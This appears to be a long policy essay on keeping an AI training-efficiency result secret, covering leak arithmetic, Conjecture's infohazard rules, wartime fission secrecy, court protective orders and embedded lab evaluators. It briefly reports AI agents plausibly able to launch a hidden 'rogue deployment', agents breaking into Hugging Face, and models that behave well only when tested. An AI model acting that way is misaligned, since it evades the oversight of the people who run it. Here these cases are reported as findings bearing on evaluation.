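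In the invented figures for result B, a research group that learns the method adds 0.9 × 0.001 = 0.0009 to the hazard, compared with 1.8 for a frontier lab. Thirty such groups together add 0.027. Nearly all the danger comes from the chance that one of them will pass the method to a frontier lab, deliberately or by accident.

Biologists have used short lists to prevent misuse. Wasil and colleagues describe scientists who discovered a new and highly lethal nerve toxin. They left its genetic sequence out of their paper but gave the sequence to colleagues who could develop an antitoxin. Result B has no countermeasure comparable to an antitoxin for readers to develop, so its owner should decide what each reader is supposed to contribute before adding them to the list.

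### Conjecture's rules

Conjecture, an AI safety company in London, has published unusually detailed rules for this kind of sharing. Its *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022) covers only information that could speed up progress towards artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work. The company expected its own safety research to produce such information. The policy gives each project one of three levels.

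| Level | Who may know | How to open it further |
|---|---|---|
| Secret | People on a written list, including outsiders | Everyone on the project and the coordinator agree to make it private |
| Private | Particular groups, such as Conjecture and another safety organisation | Everyone on the project and a strong majority of trusted outsiders agree to make it public |
| Public | Anyone | Already open |

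At Conjecture, every secret or private project has an access document that records who knows about it and which details they may repeat. Staff share information only with people who need it, and preferably by talking rather than writing. They may tell colleagues that they work on something secret, but no more. Conjecture restricts access to whole projects rather than single ideas, because people with many small secrets lose track of what they may say.

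A member who wants to add a reader to a secret project discusses it with the project leader and then tells the other members, who can object. If anyone objects, an "infohazard coordinator" decides. Even if everyone agrees, the coordinator can veto the new reader, but only for reasons the members don't know about. The first coordinator was Connor Leahy, the chief executive, who had access to every secret in the company.

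Making a project secret is easier than opening it again. Anyone can ask for a new project to start as a secret, and the coordinator needs a good reason to refuse, but every member must agree to open one. If each member independently has a 90% chance of agreeing, five members all agree 59% of the time, but 30 members do so only 4% of the time. Adding people to the list therefore makes a deliberate release less likely, while also making a leak more likely.

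Conjecture gives five examples of hazardous information. Three are code, new techniques and new theories that make training faster. The other two concern techniques that are already published. Staff must not reveal that Conjecture has used, or is even interested in using, such a technique to speed up training, because this would draw attention to the idea.

These last two examples matter for result B, though they may look excessive. Suppose a reader on the list asks a friend at a frontier lab whether anyone there has looked into a particular part of training. The reader hasn't revealed the method, but the friend has a good idea of where to search. In the earlier illustration, a hint like this cut the lab's search from 40 ideas to ten.

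Leahy had earlier co-founded EleutherAI, which blamed the announcement of GPT-3 for nearly all the damage. Both organizations acted on a similar belief, but EleutherAI went on to release its own models, while Conjecture decided not to disclose even its interests.

The original policy was still online in August 2026. A later version, Conjecture's *Information Hazard Policy* (2022), keeps the original date but lists the coordinator's successors by job title instead of by name. It still requires trusted outsiders to approve a private project before it becomes public, but no longer suggests who they might be. The company had promised to review the policy every quarter, but the revision was not very thorough, since another passage still lists the original successors by their first names.

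None of this shows whether staff followed the rules. Employees signed non-disclosure agreements, but the company's leaders could change the policy whenever they liked. Conjecture said in 2023 that many organisations had praised the policy but none had publicly committed to anything similar.

### Secrecy by default and credit for unpublished work

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, had adopted a simpler rule in 2018, announcing that its new research would be "nondisclosed by default". Results would stay inside the institute unless somebody decided to release them, usually for a specific safety benefit. Nate Soares, then its executive director, argued that this would also help its researchers think, because they had been avoiding ideas that might be dangerous to publish and would feel freer if they didn't have to publish anything.

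Two years later, MIRI said that this research had largely failed and that it was looking for other approaches. Outsiders had seen too little of the work to judge whether secrecy had contributed to the failure. MIRI's rule offers little guidance to an owner who wants a few outside readers, because MIRI usually shared results only with its own staff.

Researchers elsewhere have a strong reason to publish, since papers help them get jobs and better pay. Wasil and colleagues propose a way to stay silent without giving up the credit:

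1. The researchers write up the finding, record the date in a way that they cannot alter later, and store the paper in an encrypted private repository.
2. They add a short statement explaining why they are withholding it.
3. They publish both documents when another team publishes a sufficiently similar finding.
4. If nobody does so within a set time, they may publish anyway.

In the 1670s, Robert Hooke announced his law of springs as the anagram *ceiiinosssttuv*, and later revealed that it stood for *ut tensio, sic vis*, "as the extension, so the force". Today a researcher can run a paper through a program that turns it into a short string of characters, called a hash, and publish only the hash. Nobody can work out the paper from the hash, but anyone who later receives the paper can run the same program and check that the hashes match.

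Two teams would still have to share the credit, and someone would have to decide whether their findings were similar enough. Useful safety information might also stay restricted, so Wasil and colleagues suggest letting researchers appeal for an exemption.

Result B's paper comes out after a rival publishes, but frontier labs tend to keep efficient training methods to themselves. All five could be using the method while the discoverer waits for one of them to publish it. If a small team publishes first, a second paper confirming the saving at full scale would give the labs more reason to try the method. A repository removes one motive for publishing, but the owner still has to decide when it is safe to publish and who can read the paper before then.

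### How likely a list is to leak

Conjecture justified its caution with a calculation. If each of 30 people has a 99% chance of keeping all the company's secrets, the chance that all 30 do so is 0.99³⁰, or 74%. At 95% each, it falls to 21%, and at 90% to 4%.

Wasil and colleagues make a similar calculation for people who each have a 99.5% chance of keeping a secret. Among 500 such people, the chance of a leak is 92%. For 100 people, they mistakenly give 60%, which is roughly the chance that nobody leaks; the chance of a leak is 39%.

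The same calculation works for result B. Suppose readers leak independently and any leak reaches all five frontier labs, which together add 9 to the hazard. The total hazard is then 9 times the chance of at least one leak, plus the small amount from the readers' own use of the method.

| Readers | Chance that each leaks | Chance of at least one leak | Hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 research groups | 0.1% | 63% | 6.6 |
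| 30 research groups | 0.1% | 3% | 0.3 |
| 30 research groups | 1% | 26% | 2.4 |

Ordinary vetting, which admits the labs, gave a hazard of 9.9. Excluding the labs cuts this to 0.9 if none of the 1,000 research groups on the list leaks the results. If there is even a small chance of leaks, excluding the labs removes only a third of the hazard. Cutting the list to 30 groups removes most of the remaining hazard, provided the groups are careful.

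The owner should count people instead of institutions. If each of the 30 groups has ten members, and each member has a 0.1% chance of leaking, each group has about a 1% chance of leaking and the hazard is 2.4 again. Listing one professor per university is much safer than listing 30 whole laboratories.

The risk of a leak also grows over time. If 30 people each have a 0.1% chance of leaking each month, the chance of a leak is 30% over one year and 97% over ten. *My Mental Model of Infohazards*, a forum post that presents its views as unusual, argues that the only stable numbers of people who can know a secret are zero, one and everyone. With these figures, that is nearly right over a decade but too pessimistic over a year. Keeping result B secret for a year may be enough, because a lab might well discover the method itself before long.

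Nobody knows the leak rates, but even companies with large security teams have leaks. Zvi reports in *AI #162* that within about a week in spring 2026, the public learned of Anthropic's unreleased Mythos model and got the full source code of Claude Code, the company's programming tool.

Some people also steal secrets on purpose. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that OpenAI discovered an alleged spy, whom the FBI arrested. Conjecture designed its policy to prevent accidental leaks and left spies to other security measures. A university researcher is probably easier to steal from than a frontier lab, though a thief would first have to know that the researcher had something valuable. Anyone who saw the access document would know this, so the owner has to protect the list as well as the method.

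### Readers who take jobs at the labs

The calculation treats leaks as independent, but they aren't, because a few frontier labs are trying to hire the same kinds of people. When a lab starts a hiring drive, every reader on the list becomes more likely to join that lab.

In *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment*, Hashim lists three economists and two philosophers who had recently left universities for Anthropic or Google DeepMind, and a former White House adviser who had joined OpenAI. He notes that an entry-level research economist at Anthropic earns nearly three times as much as a typical American professor in fields such as economics and philosophy. Access to the companies' unpublished work may be even more tempting than the salary. The labs hired none of these people to make training cheaper, but someone who could improve result B would presumably be at least as attractive to them.

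Suppose there is a 10% chance of a hiring drive that raises each reader's chance of leaking from 0.1% to 10%. With 30 readers, the chance that at least one leaks is 96% if the drive happens and 3% if it doesn't, or 12% overall. That makes the hazard about 1.1, nearly four times the 0.3 in the table.

The possible hiring drive also makes shortening the list less useful. If each reader independently has a 0.1% chance of leaking, cutting the list from 30 readers to ten reduces the chance of a leak by about two thirds. With the possible hiring drive, the same cut reduces it by only about 40%, because even ten readers are likely to include one who leaks if the labs start hiring.

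A non-disclosure agreement can stop a reader who later joins a lab from describing the method to new colleagues, but the reader will still remember it. When the team is choosing between several experiments, the reader may favour the right one without explaining why, perhaps without noticing the method's influence. The owner could ask readers not to join a lab for a year or two, but that would put off many good readers. California, where several leading labs are based, also generally doesn't enforce agreements that restrict where people can work.

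The people best able to find a flaw in result B are often the people a lab would most like to hire. Choosing readers for their expertise therefore brings back the problem with ordinary vetting, but in a milder form, because most of them will not join a lab.

### Nuclear fission, 1939 to 1942

Physicists faced a similar problem just before the Second World War. In December 1938, the chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found in Berlin that uranium atoms could split. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in New York, saw that if each split released enough neutrons to cause further splits, the resulting chain reaction might power a bomb. He feared having the world's most competent nuclear physicists as readers, because some of them worked in Germany, and a check of credentials would have admitted them all.

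On 2 February 1939 Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie, who led a strong group in Paris, suggesting that physicists might have to stop publishing on the subject. Szilard and Enrico Fermi, at Columbia University, held back their own measurements that spring. Joliot-Curie's group had already published evidence in March that splitting uranium releases neutrons. When Szilard's allies pressed Joliot-Curie by telegram to join a wider agreement, he replied that the proposal was reasonable but too late, since American newspapers had already heard about related work.

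His group published its next paper on 22 April, estimating that each split released about 3.5 neutrons. The true number is closer to 2.5, but either would allow a chain reaction. Two days later Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth, in Hamburg, wrote to the German military about the possibility of a new explosive. The Columbia physicists had given up waiting and published as well, so one group outside the agreement had been enough to end it.

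A second attempt, in 1940, was more successful. Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, organised a committee under the National Research Council, and American journals sent it their papers on fission. If the committee thought a paper was dangerous, it asked the authors to hold it back. They nearly always agreed, partly because the journal was in effect a time-stamped repository, which recorded when the paper had arrived and could print it after the war. The *Physical Review* received a letter about the discovery of plutonium in January 1941 and published it in 1946 with the original date.

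Withholding one measurement may have greatly delayed the German nuclear project. Fermi found in 1940 that pure graphite absorbed few enough neutrons to be useful in a reactor, and Szilard persuaded him not to publish the figure. In Germany, Walther Bothe measured graphite that was less pure than he thought and concluded that it wouldn't work. The German project relied on heavy water, which was scarce. Historians disagree about how much the secrecy delayed the project, since some German scientists suspected impurities and the project had far less money and industrial support than the American one.

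The halt in publication was itself a clue to the American bomb project. In early 1942, Georgy Flerov, a Soviet physicist serving in the air force, visited a university library and looked for reactions to one of his own discoveries. He found that American journals had stopped printing work on fission and that the field's leading researchers no longer appeared in them. He concluded that the Americans were building a bomb, and in April he wrote to Stalin. The Soviet government restarted its nuclear research later that year, but Flerov's letter was at most one of the reasons, because Soviet spies had already sent home British plans for a bomb.

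Three lessons apply to result B. A voluntary agreement among discoverers fails if one capable group refuses to join. Joliot-Curie replied with the argument from inevitability, which Shevlane and Dafoe advise owners to set aside. Authors find it easier to wait if they will still get the credit. Withholding one reliable measurement can help even when everyone understands the general idea. For result B, that measurement is the evidence that the saving holds at full scale.

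Flerov's inference is less of a danger today. He noticed that a busy field had suddenly stopped publishing, but frontier labs have published little about their training methods for years, so one missing paper would hardly stand out. A lab might notice if a dozen academics who usually write about efficient training all stopped at once.

The physicists who kept quiet were mostly on one side in a war and feared readers on the other, so they could sort people roughly by country. But the owner of result B fears companies in its own country, which may be its employer, its funder or its readers' next employer. It also can't use a war to make a patriotic argument for silence. Breit also had the support of the journals, in a field small enough for one committee to follow.

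Physicists who learned about fission also needed years of industrial work before they could build a weapon. The frontier labs, by contrast, already have their data centres and could use result B in their next large training run. Above all, Szilard didn't want to slow the technology everywhere. By late 1939 he was urging the American government to fund it, and secrecy protected a project that was moving as fast as it could. Fission is good evidence that scientists can hide results from expert rivals for a few years, but we can infer little from it about whether they would do so to slow their whole field down.

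### What secrecy costs research

The main drawback for most owners is that they lose criticism. *Strong Infohazard Norms Lead To Predictable Failure Modes* (Beren, 2023) describes researchers who had kept an idea secret because they thought it might greatly advance AI. When they told Beren, he often recognised an idea that had been published years earlier and had produced mixed results. They hadn't searched the literature thoroughly, because they saw no point in checking whether an idea was new if they didn't plan to pursue it. Beren had worked at Conjecture, but he doesn't say which organisations he means.

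Secrecy also makes people repeat each other's failures. Academics rarely publish experiments that didn't work, so an apparent gap in the literature may be an idea that several doctoral students have already tried and abandoned. A short list can prevent some of this repetition if it includes someone who knows about those failures. But those people are especially likely to have worked at a frontier lab or to have close friends there.

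Beren doubts that a trusted group can replace open discussion. He expects its members to be overloaded with requests and points out that important ideas often come from people nobody would have put on the list. Einstein, for example, was a patent clerk in 1905. Beren argues that AI would have progressed far more slowly if only the leading machine-learning experts of 2012 had been allowed to read new work.

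That last example is a reason for secrecy if the owner wants to avoid acceleration, but it becomes an objection if secrecy also slows safety research, as Beren believes it does. There are far fewer safety researchers than capabilities researchers, and they lose more by hiding useful work from one another. The owner of result B can avoid much of this harm by withholding only the training method.

The overload may also be manageable. Wasil and colleagues, who propose that each lab set up a board to review risky publications, estimated in 2023 that each board would need to examine only three to ten major decisions in full. An owner with one result would ask much less of its readers. But if everyone in the field sent every promising idea to the same few experts, those experts would soon have too much to read.

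Keeping secrets is also hard on people. Conjecture warned that many of its staff were young immigrants who socialized mostly with colleagues, and that someone who felt isolated was more likely to leak. It considered giving people some non-secret work, putting close friends on the same project and adding a support person who would know only the outlines of the secret work. It promised none of these, and said that by default it should avoid employing people who found secrets difficult. An outside reader may find secrecy harder, because nobody else in the reader's department is on the list. Letting the readers talk to one another would help and also improve their criticism.

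Finally, secrecy gives power to whoever controls the list. Beren observed that access to secrets becomes a mark of status and that people gain prestige by hinting at dangerous ideas that nobody can examine. In a worse case, leaders can justify a decision with reasons they refuse to share, keep employees from comparing what they know, or threaten to fire a whistleblower for leaking.

Conjecture tried to guard against this. It insisted that access was no sign of rank and that a junior engineer might know things a senior one didn't. The rules applied to executives, and if colleagues accused Leahy of leaking, the next person in line would judge the case. These precautions are reasonable, but they depend on a handful of senior colleagues. Employees who didn't already know the secret couldn't see how the company had reached its verdict, so they would have to trust the leaders.

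Such costs tend to grow with time. *Thoughts on the weapon of openness* argues that secrecy often brings its largest gains early, and that an organisation can later publicise those successes while hiding its current failures. People may then keep supporting the secrecy after it has started to do more harm than good. An owner can reduce this risk by setting a date when the secrecy ends unless the readers agree to extend it. This reverses Conjecture's rule, under which a project stays secret unless everyone agrees to open it.

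Beren himself would keep some results secret, such as, in his extreme example, a technique that makes training 100 times faster. He would accept that an idea is dangerous only with strong evidence that it advances AI more than a typical paper at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, that it works on real systems at scale, that the field doesn't already know about it, and that it has no bearing on safety. Result B probably meets all four conditions, unless one of the labs has already found it and kept it secret.

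Most real ideas would fail a test that requires evidence at scale, because only a few organisations can afford to gather it. Beren would treat an untested idea as harmless, which is usually right, since most new ideas don't work. But an academic who has tried a promising method only on small models needs help from someone with far more computing power to test it at scale, and the obvious place to ask is a frontier lab.

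## Sharing with reviewers who judge but do not build

An academic who needs a promising method tested at scale could take it to a reviewer instead of a frontier lab. The reviewer would be able to assess the method but would neither develop frontier systems nor work for anyone who does. Outsiders would receive the reviewer's verdict but not the method.

Suppose a government department wants to know whether result B is real, so that it can prepare for stronger models arriving sooner. The reviewers read a description of the method, inspect the code and test the method on models of several sizes. They then tell the department whether the saving is real and up to what model size it holds, but not how the method works.

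These tests need a lot of computing power, 28 units in the earlier example, because an outside reviewer has no results from the old method to compare against. The department could rent the computers or borrow them from a national research centre. It should end the reviewer's access afterwards, because a reviewer who knows result B and controls a large data centre could start building.

The reviewers also have to word the verdict carefully, since even knowing the size of the saving would help a frontier lab. They could answer the department privately, or warn the public only that models may improve faster than expected. A vague warning would help the labs less but also give everyone else less reason to act.

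Reviewers who only need to confirm the saving may not have to see the method. The owner could train one model the old way with 10 units of computing and another the new way with 7, on machines that the reviewers meter. The reviewers would then give both models a test the owner has never seen. If the scores match, the saving is probably real at that size, and the reviewers have learned little that would help a lab. Someone would still have to read the code to rule out cheating, such as starting from a partly trained model, or to check whether the method makes models harder to control.

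### What to check instead of legitimacy

A reviewer's degrees and clean record don't show whether the reviewer might speed up a frontier lab. The owner needs to check other things.

| What to check | Evidence to ask for | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The reviewer doesn't help develop frontier models | A list of current projects, including unpaid advice | The reviewer starts a new project later |
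| No frontier lab employs or funds the reviewer | Contracts, grants and shareholdings | The money comes through a foundation or a relative |
| The reviewer won't join a lab soon | A signed cooling-off agreement | A court refuses to enforce it |
| The reviewer works on secure premises | A room with offline computers and no phones | The reviewer remembers the method |
| Someone controls what leaves the room | A person who reads all notes and drafts first | That person removes criticism along with the method |

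Ordinary vetting can admit a frontier lab, which fails the first of these five checks, and might reject a retired engineer with no institutional affiliation who passes all five.

The owner of the results shouldn't have sole control over what reviewers disclose, since an owner who dislikes their verdict could call it confidential. A better rule would let the owner remove technical details but not conclusions, and would send disputes to someone both sides trust.

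### How courts keep secrets from competitors

American courts have dealt with a similar problem for decades. When competitors sue each other, each side's lawyers may need to read the other's trade secrets to argue the case. The judge can issue a protective order that limits who reads the documents and usually forbids using them outside the lawsuit.

The main test comes from *U.S. Steel Corporation v. United States* (1984), in the Federal Circuit, the appeals court that hears American patent and trade cases. U.S. Steel wanted its staff lawyers to read several volumes of confidential information in a dispute over steel imports. A trade court had given access to other parties' outside lawyers but refused it to U.S. Steel's staff lawyers, although it accepted that they took no part in competitive decisions. The trade court feared that they might accidentally disclose the information inside the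 company, and assumed that they might later move to other jobs there.

The appeals court held that a judge can't exclude lawyers merely because a company employs them. The judge must look at what each lawyer does, especially any involvement in "competitive decisionmaking". This means advising on or taking part in a client's decisions, such as pricing or product design, made in light of similar information about a competitor.

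*In re Deutsche Bank* (Federal Circuit, 2010) applied this test to lawyers who also write patent applications. Island Intellectual Property had sued the bank over patents on deposit-sweep services, which automatically move customers' cash between accounts, and had 19 related applications pending. A lawyer who read the bank's technical secrets could use them, even unintentionally, to shape those applications. An interim order therefore let Island's lead lawyer read the secret papers only if he stayed out of patent work in that field until a year after the case ended.

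The Federal Circuit quoted an earlier ruling that "it is very difficult for the human mind to compartmentalize" what it has learned, however good the person's intentions. It held that a bar on later work must reasonably reflect the risk. A judge has to consider what information triggers the bar, which activities and subjects it covers, and how long it lasts. Financial data wouldn't normally justify a bar on patent work, but information about an invention still under development might. A lawyer who only files paperwork can usually get an exemption, but one who writes or amends patent claims usually can't. The court sent the question of the lead lawyer's exemption back to the lower court because nobody had established what he did in practice.

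It also admitted that the qualities that make a lawyer valuable to a client often create the risk. The owner of result B has the same problem with experts.

A frontier lab's head of pretraining is plainly unsuitable as a reviewer under this test. So is a professor who advises the lab one day a week, even though the professor's university has no frontier models. The lab's payroll clerk takes no part in competitive decisions, so a court might have to treat the clerk differently. Judges examine lawyers one by one because excluding a lawyer may damage the client's case. Nobody has a right to see result B, so its owner can exclude everyone who works for a lab, including the clerk, and then look closely at the remaining outsiders.

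Judge Nichols, who dissented in the Federal Circuit's 1984 case, suggested a way to avoid arguing about which lawyers to trust. An expert acceptable to both sides would read the documents and advise the court "in sanitized terms", without revealing trade secrets. This is very close to showing a reviewer the method and giving outsiders the reviewer's verdict.

Companies planning a merger do something similar. Until the deal closes they are still competitors, and antitrust law limits what they can tell each other about prices, costs and customers. So they appoint a clean team, typically outside lawyers and consultants, and sometimes employees with no role in sales or pricing. The team reads both companies' figures and gives executives only totals and conclusions, such as how much the merged company might save. Employees on the team often agree to stay out of related commercial jobs for some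 months if the deal collapses. A few months may be enough because prices go out of date, whereas a training method can stay useful for years.

A judge can also punish a lawyer who breaks a protective order, and the lawyer may lose the right to practise. Most patents and many applications eventually become public, so a company can check whether a rival's new claims look suspiciously like its own secrets. The owner of result B has only a contract and no such way to check.

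### Government reviewers

The UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), are government bodies with no models to sell. They test frontier models under voluntary agreements with the developers. In late 2024, the UK institute and CAISI, which then had a different name, jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release. They sent the companies their findings and published reports.

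The testers measured what the models could do, which reveals little about how to train one. A tester who later joins a lab therefore brings little dangerous know-how. For the same reason, this testing is weak evidence of how well the institutes could judge a method like result B, although they have secure premises and technical staff.

A 2024 proposal for coordinated disclosure would give governments a larger role. A US government office would collect reports of dangerous AI capabilities from developers and other researchers, and pass the important ones to agencies and companies that could prepare a defence. The idea comes from the private reporting of software flaws.

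This would suit result A, the procedure for finding software flaws, but it could make result B more dangerous because AI developers are among the defenders who might receive reports. The proposal also asks developers to set up ways for independent researchers to report to them directly, so an academic who followed it could hand result B to a frontier lab. The proposal mainly covers abilities such as helping to build weapons or evading human control, so it might not cover a cheaper training method. A version meant to limit acceleration would need an office that does not pass on technical details.

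A government may also want faster progress. CAISI belongs to the Department of Commerce, which exists partly to promote American industry. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) describes President Trump as unwilling to slow the growth of an industry that drives the economy. A government that believed it was in a race with China could pass result B to its own leading labs, and its officials would think they were doing their duty. The owner could reduce this danger by showing the method only to an institute's technical staff and sending ministers only the verdict, but the staff work for the ministers, who could order them to reveal more.

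### What METR saw and what it could publish

Independent non-profits don't have this problem, and METR has reviewed more of the labs' secrets than most. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the group's first Frontier Risk Report, published in May, drew on access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies also disclosed some non-public facts, such as how they used the models internally. METR reached a conclusion that the public could hardly have reached alone, that AI agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment" (a group of agents running on their own without anyone knowing).

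*Total research transparency would be nice* (Cotra, 2026) describes the work behind the report. METR sent the companies a questionnaire, and every question needed an obvious connection to the risk that models would pursue aims of their own. METR asked whether any model reasoned internally in something other than English, and all four companies said that none was designed to. It couldn't ask a company to describe its training process in detail. Lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers before METR received them, and the companies could redact anything from the published version.

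For months, only a tiny group at METR could see and discuss all the material. Cotra writes that many new considerations came up once they could talk to a wider range of people. Beren made the same complaint about secrecy in general.

The narrow questions probably limited acceleration, because METR's staff couldn't take elsewhere a training process that nobody had described to them. But they also had little chance of discovering a danger they hadn't thought to ask about.

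A reviewer can at least tell readers how much of a verdict rests on unpublished evidence. METR also reviewed the section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on the danger of AI automating research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists the unpublished material it used, including five passages missing from the public version, a draft of Anthropic's internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR tried to mark each conclusion that depended on evidence readers couldn't see, so that they would know which ones they had to take on trust.

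### Evaluators inside the labs

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that a METR team had started to receive this access and that METR would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic said it can't make all its safety information public because some of it could help malicious people and some, such as details of computing and training, is commercially sensitive. Evaluators would instead see the information and share evidence and "reasoned conclusions". Anthropic has adopted much the same design for its own secrets, but not in order to avoid speeding up its rivals.

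Evaluators have good reasons to want deep access. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model couldn't have caught the agents that broke into Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development. But an evaluator who can follow development like an employee may come across dozens of methods like result B, so the access that improves the safety review also increases what the evaluator could tell a rival.

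OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors on 16 November. The protocols in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* include a secure on-site environment, conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, which reflect several of the concerns in the earlier table.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers | Six people for four months |
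| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Samples of models and records from that run |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks on site |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models, to monitor and debug training | OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |

Goodfire doesn't fit the definition of a non-building reviewer well, since debugging a lab's training runs is part of developing its models. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* compares the arrangement to contract work. It also cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. If Goodfire had accepted, everyone there would have become an employee of a frontier lab and brought along whatever they had learned from anyone else.

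The four agreements give much less access than Altman promised. thezvi notes that they are short pilots without access to OpenAI's internal chat, and that none checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that in many cases OpenAI approves each team member and chooses which employees the team can speak to. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but critics with no such dispute have made similar points, including three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired.

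Some of these limits would make sense if they were meant to contain training methods. An assessor who stays for six weeks and sees one training run learns less than one who has free access for a year. But choosing whom assessors talk to restricts what they learn about accidents as well as training. A company worried about acceleration could restrict training code to the few assessors who need it and still open its incident records to all of them.

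The publication rules are more promising. Under its agreement, Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls these "meta-transparency" rights. The owner of result B could copy them almost unchanged, so that reviewers always disclose what the owner kept from them without ever describing the method.

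Tight control of information can also frighten people who ought to talk. In October OpenAI fired three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive company information. Two of them told CNBC they believed they were really fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this. One of the two said former colleagues were now afraid to speak. Staff need written rules on what they can tell a reviewer, because without them the cautious ones will say nothing.

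### Who pays the reviewer

A reviewer who depends on a lab has a reason to judge it kindly. With result B, the reviewer might also do the lab a favour by passing on something useful. Anthropic says its evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally.

Anthropic's choice of Accenture, a consulting firm, tests that principle. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays directly for Accenture's evaluation and that the two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators shouldn't do other significant business with the labs they assess. Accenture would be a poor choice for result B even if its work were excellent, because it has a continuing interest in a frontier lab's success.

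METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, but labs have given it free model access and usage, which an evaluator can't easily do without. Money from governments or foundations would help, though a lab that dislikes a report can still withhold access next time. A reviewer whom a university asks to examine result B is less exposed to this pressure, at least if they don't also evaluate labs for a living.

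### Finding reviewers and keeping them

Very few reviewers are available, because only a handful of small groups do this kind of evaluation. Many of their staff have worked at labs. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, came from OpenAI. People also move from evaluation groups to labs. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of CAISI's predecessor, later joined Anthropic.

Even the existing groups have too few people. METR's team at Anthropic has six members, and in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs objects that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He expects them to spend most of their time just keeping up with the documents. Judging result B is a much smaller job that two or three people could finish, but they would still have to be among the few who understand frontier training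 and have no current tie to a lab.

AI agents could do some of the reading. An agent's memory is also easier to erase than a person's, so it could examine the method, give a verdict and retain nothing. But Mother Jones reports that the researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had to delegate much of their analysis to agents, and warned that these had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". The best agents also belong to frontier labs, so an owner who sent result B to one over the internet would be sending it to the lab's computers.

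A cooling-off period reduces the danger from reviewers who change jobs. Suppose the labs would otherwise discover result B in 18 months. A reviewer who joins a lab tomorrow could bring it forward by up to 18 months, but one who must wait a year could bring it forward by at most six. If the labs would otherwise need five years, a reviewer who waits a year could still bring it forward by up to four. The right period depends on how hard the result is to find, so a fixed one-year term would be too long for some results and far too short for others.

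The owner or a public fund could make a long wait acceptable by paying reviewers until it ends. The bar could also be narrower, as in *Deutsche Bank*, where a barred lawyer could still write patents on other subjects. A reviewer of result B might be free to join a lab's safety team but not its pretraining team. This would attract more reviewers, but a reviewer on the safety team could still reveal the result in casual conversation with the people who train the models.

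Using several reviewers makes the verdict more reliable. If each has a 30% chance of missing a serious error, and they work independently, three will all miss it only 2.7% of the time. Two more would lower this to about 0.2%, which hardly justifies two more people who could leak the method. The gain is also smaller if all the reviewers rely on the same data from the owner, since an error in that data could mislead all of them. The owner could have one pair of reviewers meter the training runs and another pair read the code, so that only the second pair would know the method.

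Outsiders still have to trust a verdict they can't reproduce, and the ways to check the reviewers are too slow to help a government that has to decide next month. The owner can publish a hash of the paper before the review starts, to prove later which paper the reviewers judged. If the method later becomes public, outsiders can also find out whether the reviewers were right. Over the years, some reviewers would build a record that gives outsiders reason to trust them.

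Outsiders may also not know enough to judge the newest methods. Cotra, who would like every lab's research open to all, thinks researchers at competing companies have "perhaps the most relevant expertise" for spotting dangerous practices. But for result B, these researchers are the readers an owner has most reason to exclude.

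## Sharing with rival labs on conditions

The owner of a result can't always exclude rival labs, because the readers who could do most to speed up AI are sometimes the only people who can remove the danger. If a lab discovers that a common training technique teaches models to hide their mistakes, only its rivals can repair the models they trained that way. A lab that wants everyone to slow down also needs its rivals to agree, and they will want evidence first.

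What a rival gains depends on whether the lab shares a warning, its position or a method. A warning describes a danger, such as a model that behaves well only when it notices a test. A lab's position is how capable its systems are compared with its rivals'. A method, such as result B, explains how to build something. Warnings are usually the safest to share, but a careless one can also reveal the lab's position or a method.

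### A policy for warnings

Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023), in *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, sketched a policy for warnings between developers. Several of them worked at Google DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic. They worried that a lab's test results could tip off competitors about its next product, and that those competitors would then rush their own. Dangerous abilities also tend to come with general ability, so a lab that reads a rival's results may learn that it is falling behind and decide to skimp on safety. Their policy has two rules:

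- **Alignment problems.** A developer promptly tells the others when a model behaves in an unexpected or seriously unwanted way. It describes the training only in outline, and adds detail only if this is absolutely necessary, particularly if a certain class of methods causes the problem.
- **Dangerous capabilities.** A developer reports when a model passes certain thresholds. It sets them high, so that the reports reveal little about its exact position, and keeps further detail until it releases the model.

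The rules differ because rivals can learn little about how good a model is from a fault but a lot from a score. A lab that reports a score of 62% on a hacking test shows its rivals almost exactly how good its model is at hacking. If it has promised to report only scores above 80%, they learn nothing until its model passes that threshold. A rival at 40% then learns that it is far behind, so a high threshold only delays the problem.

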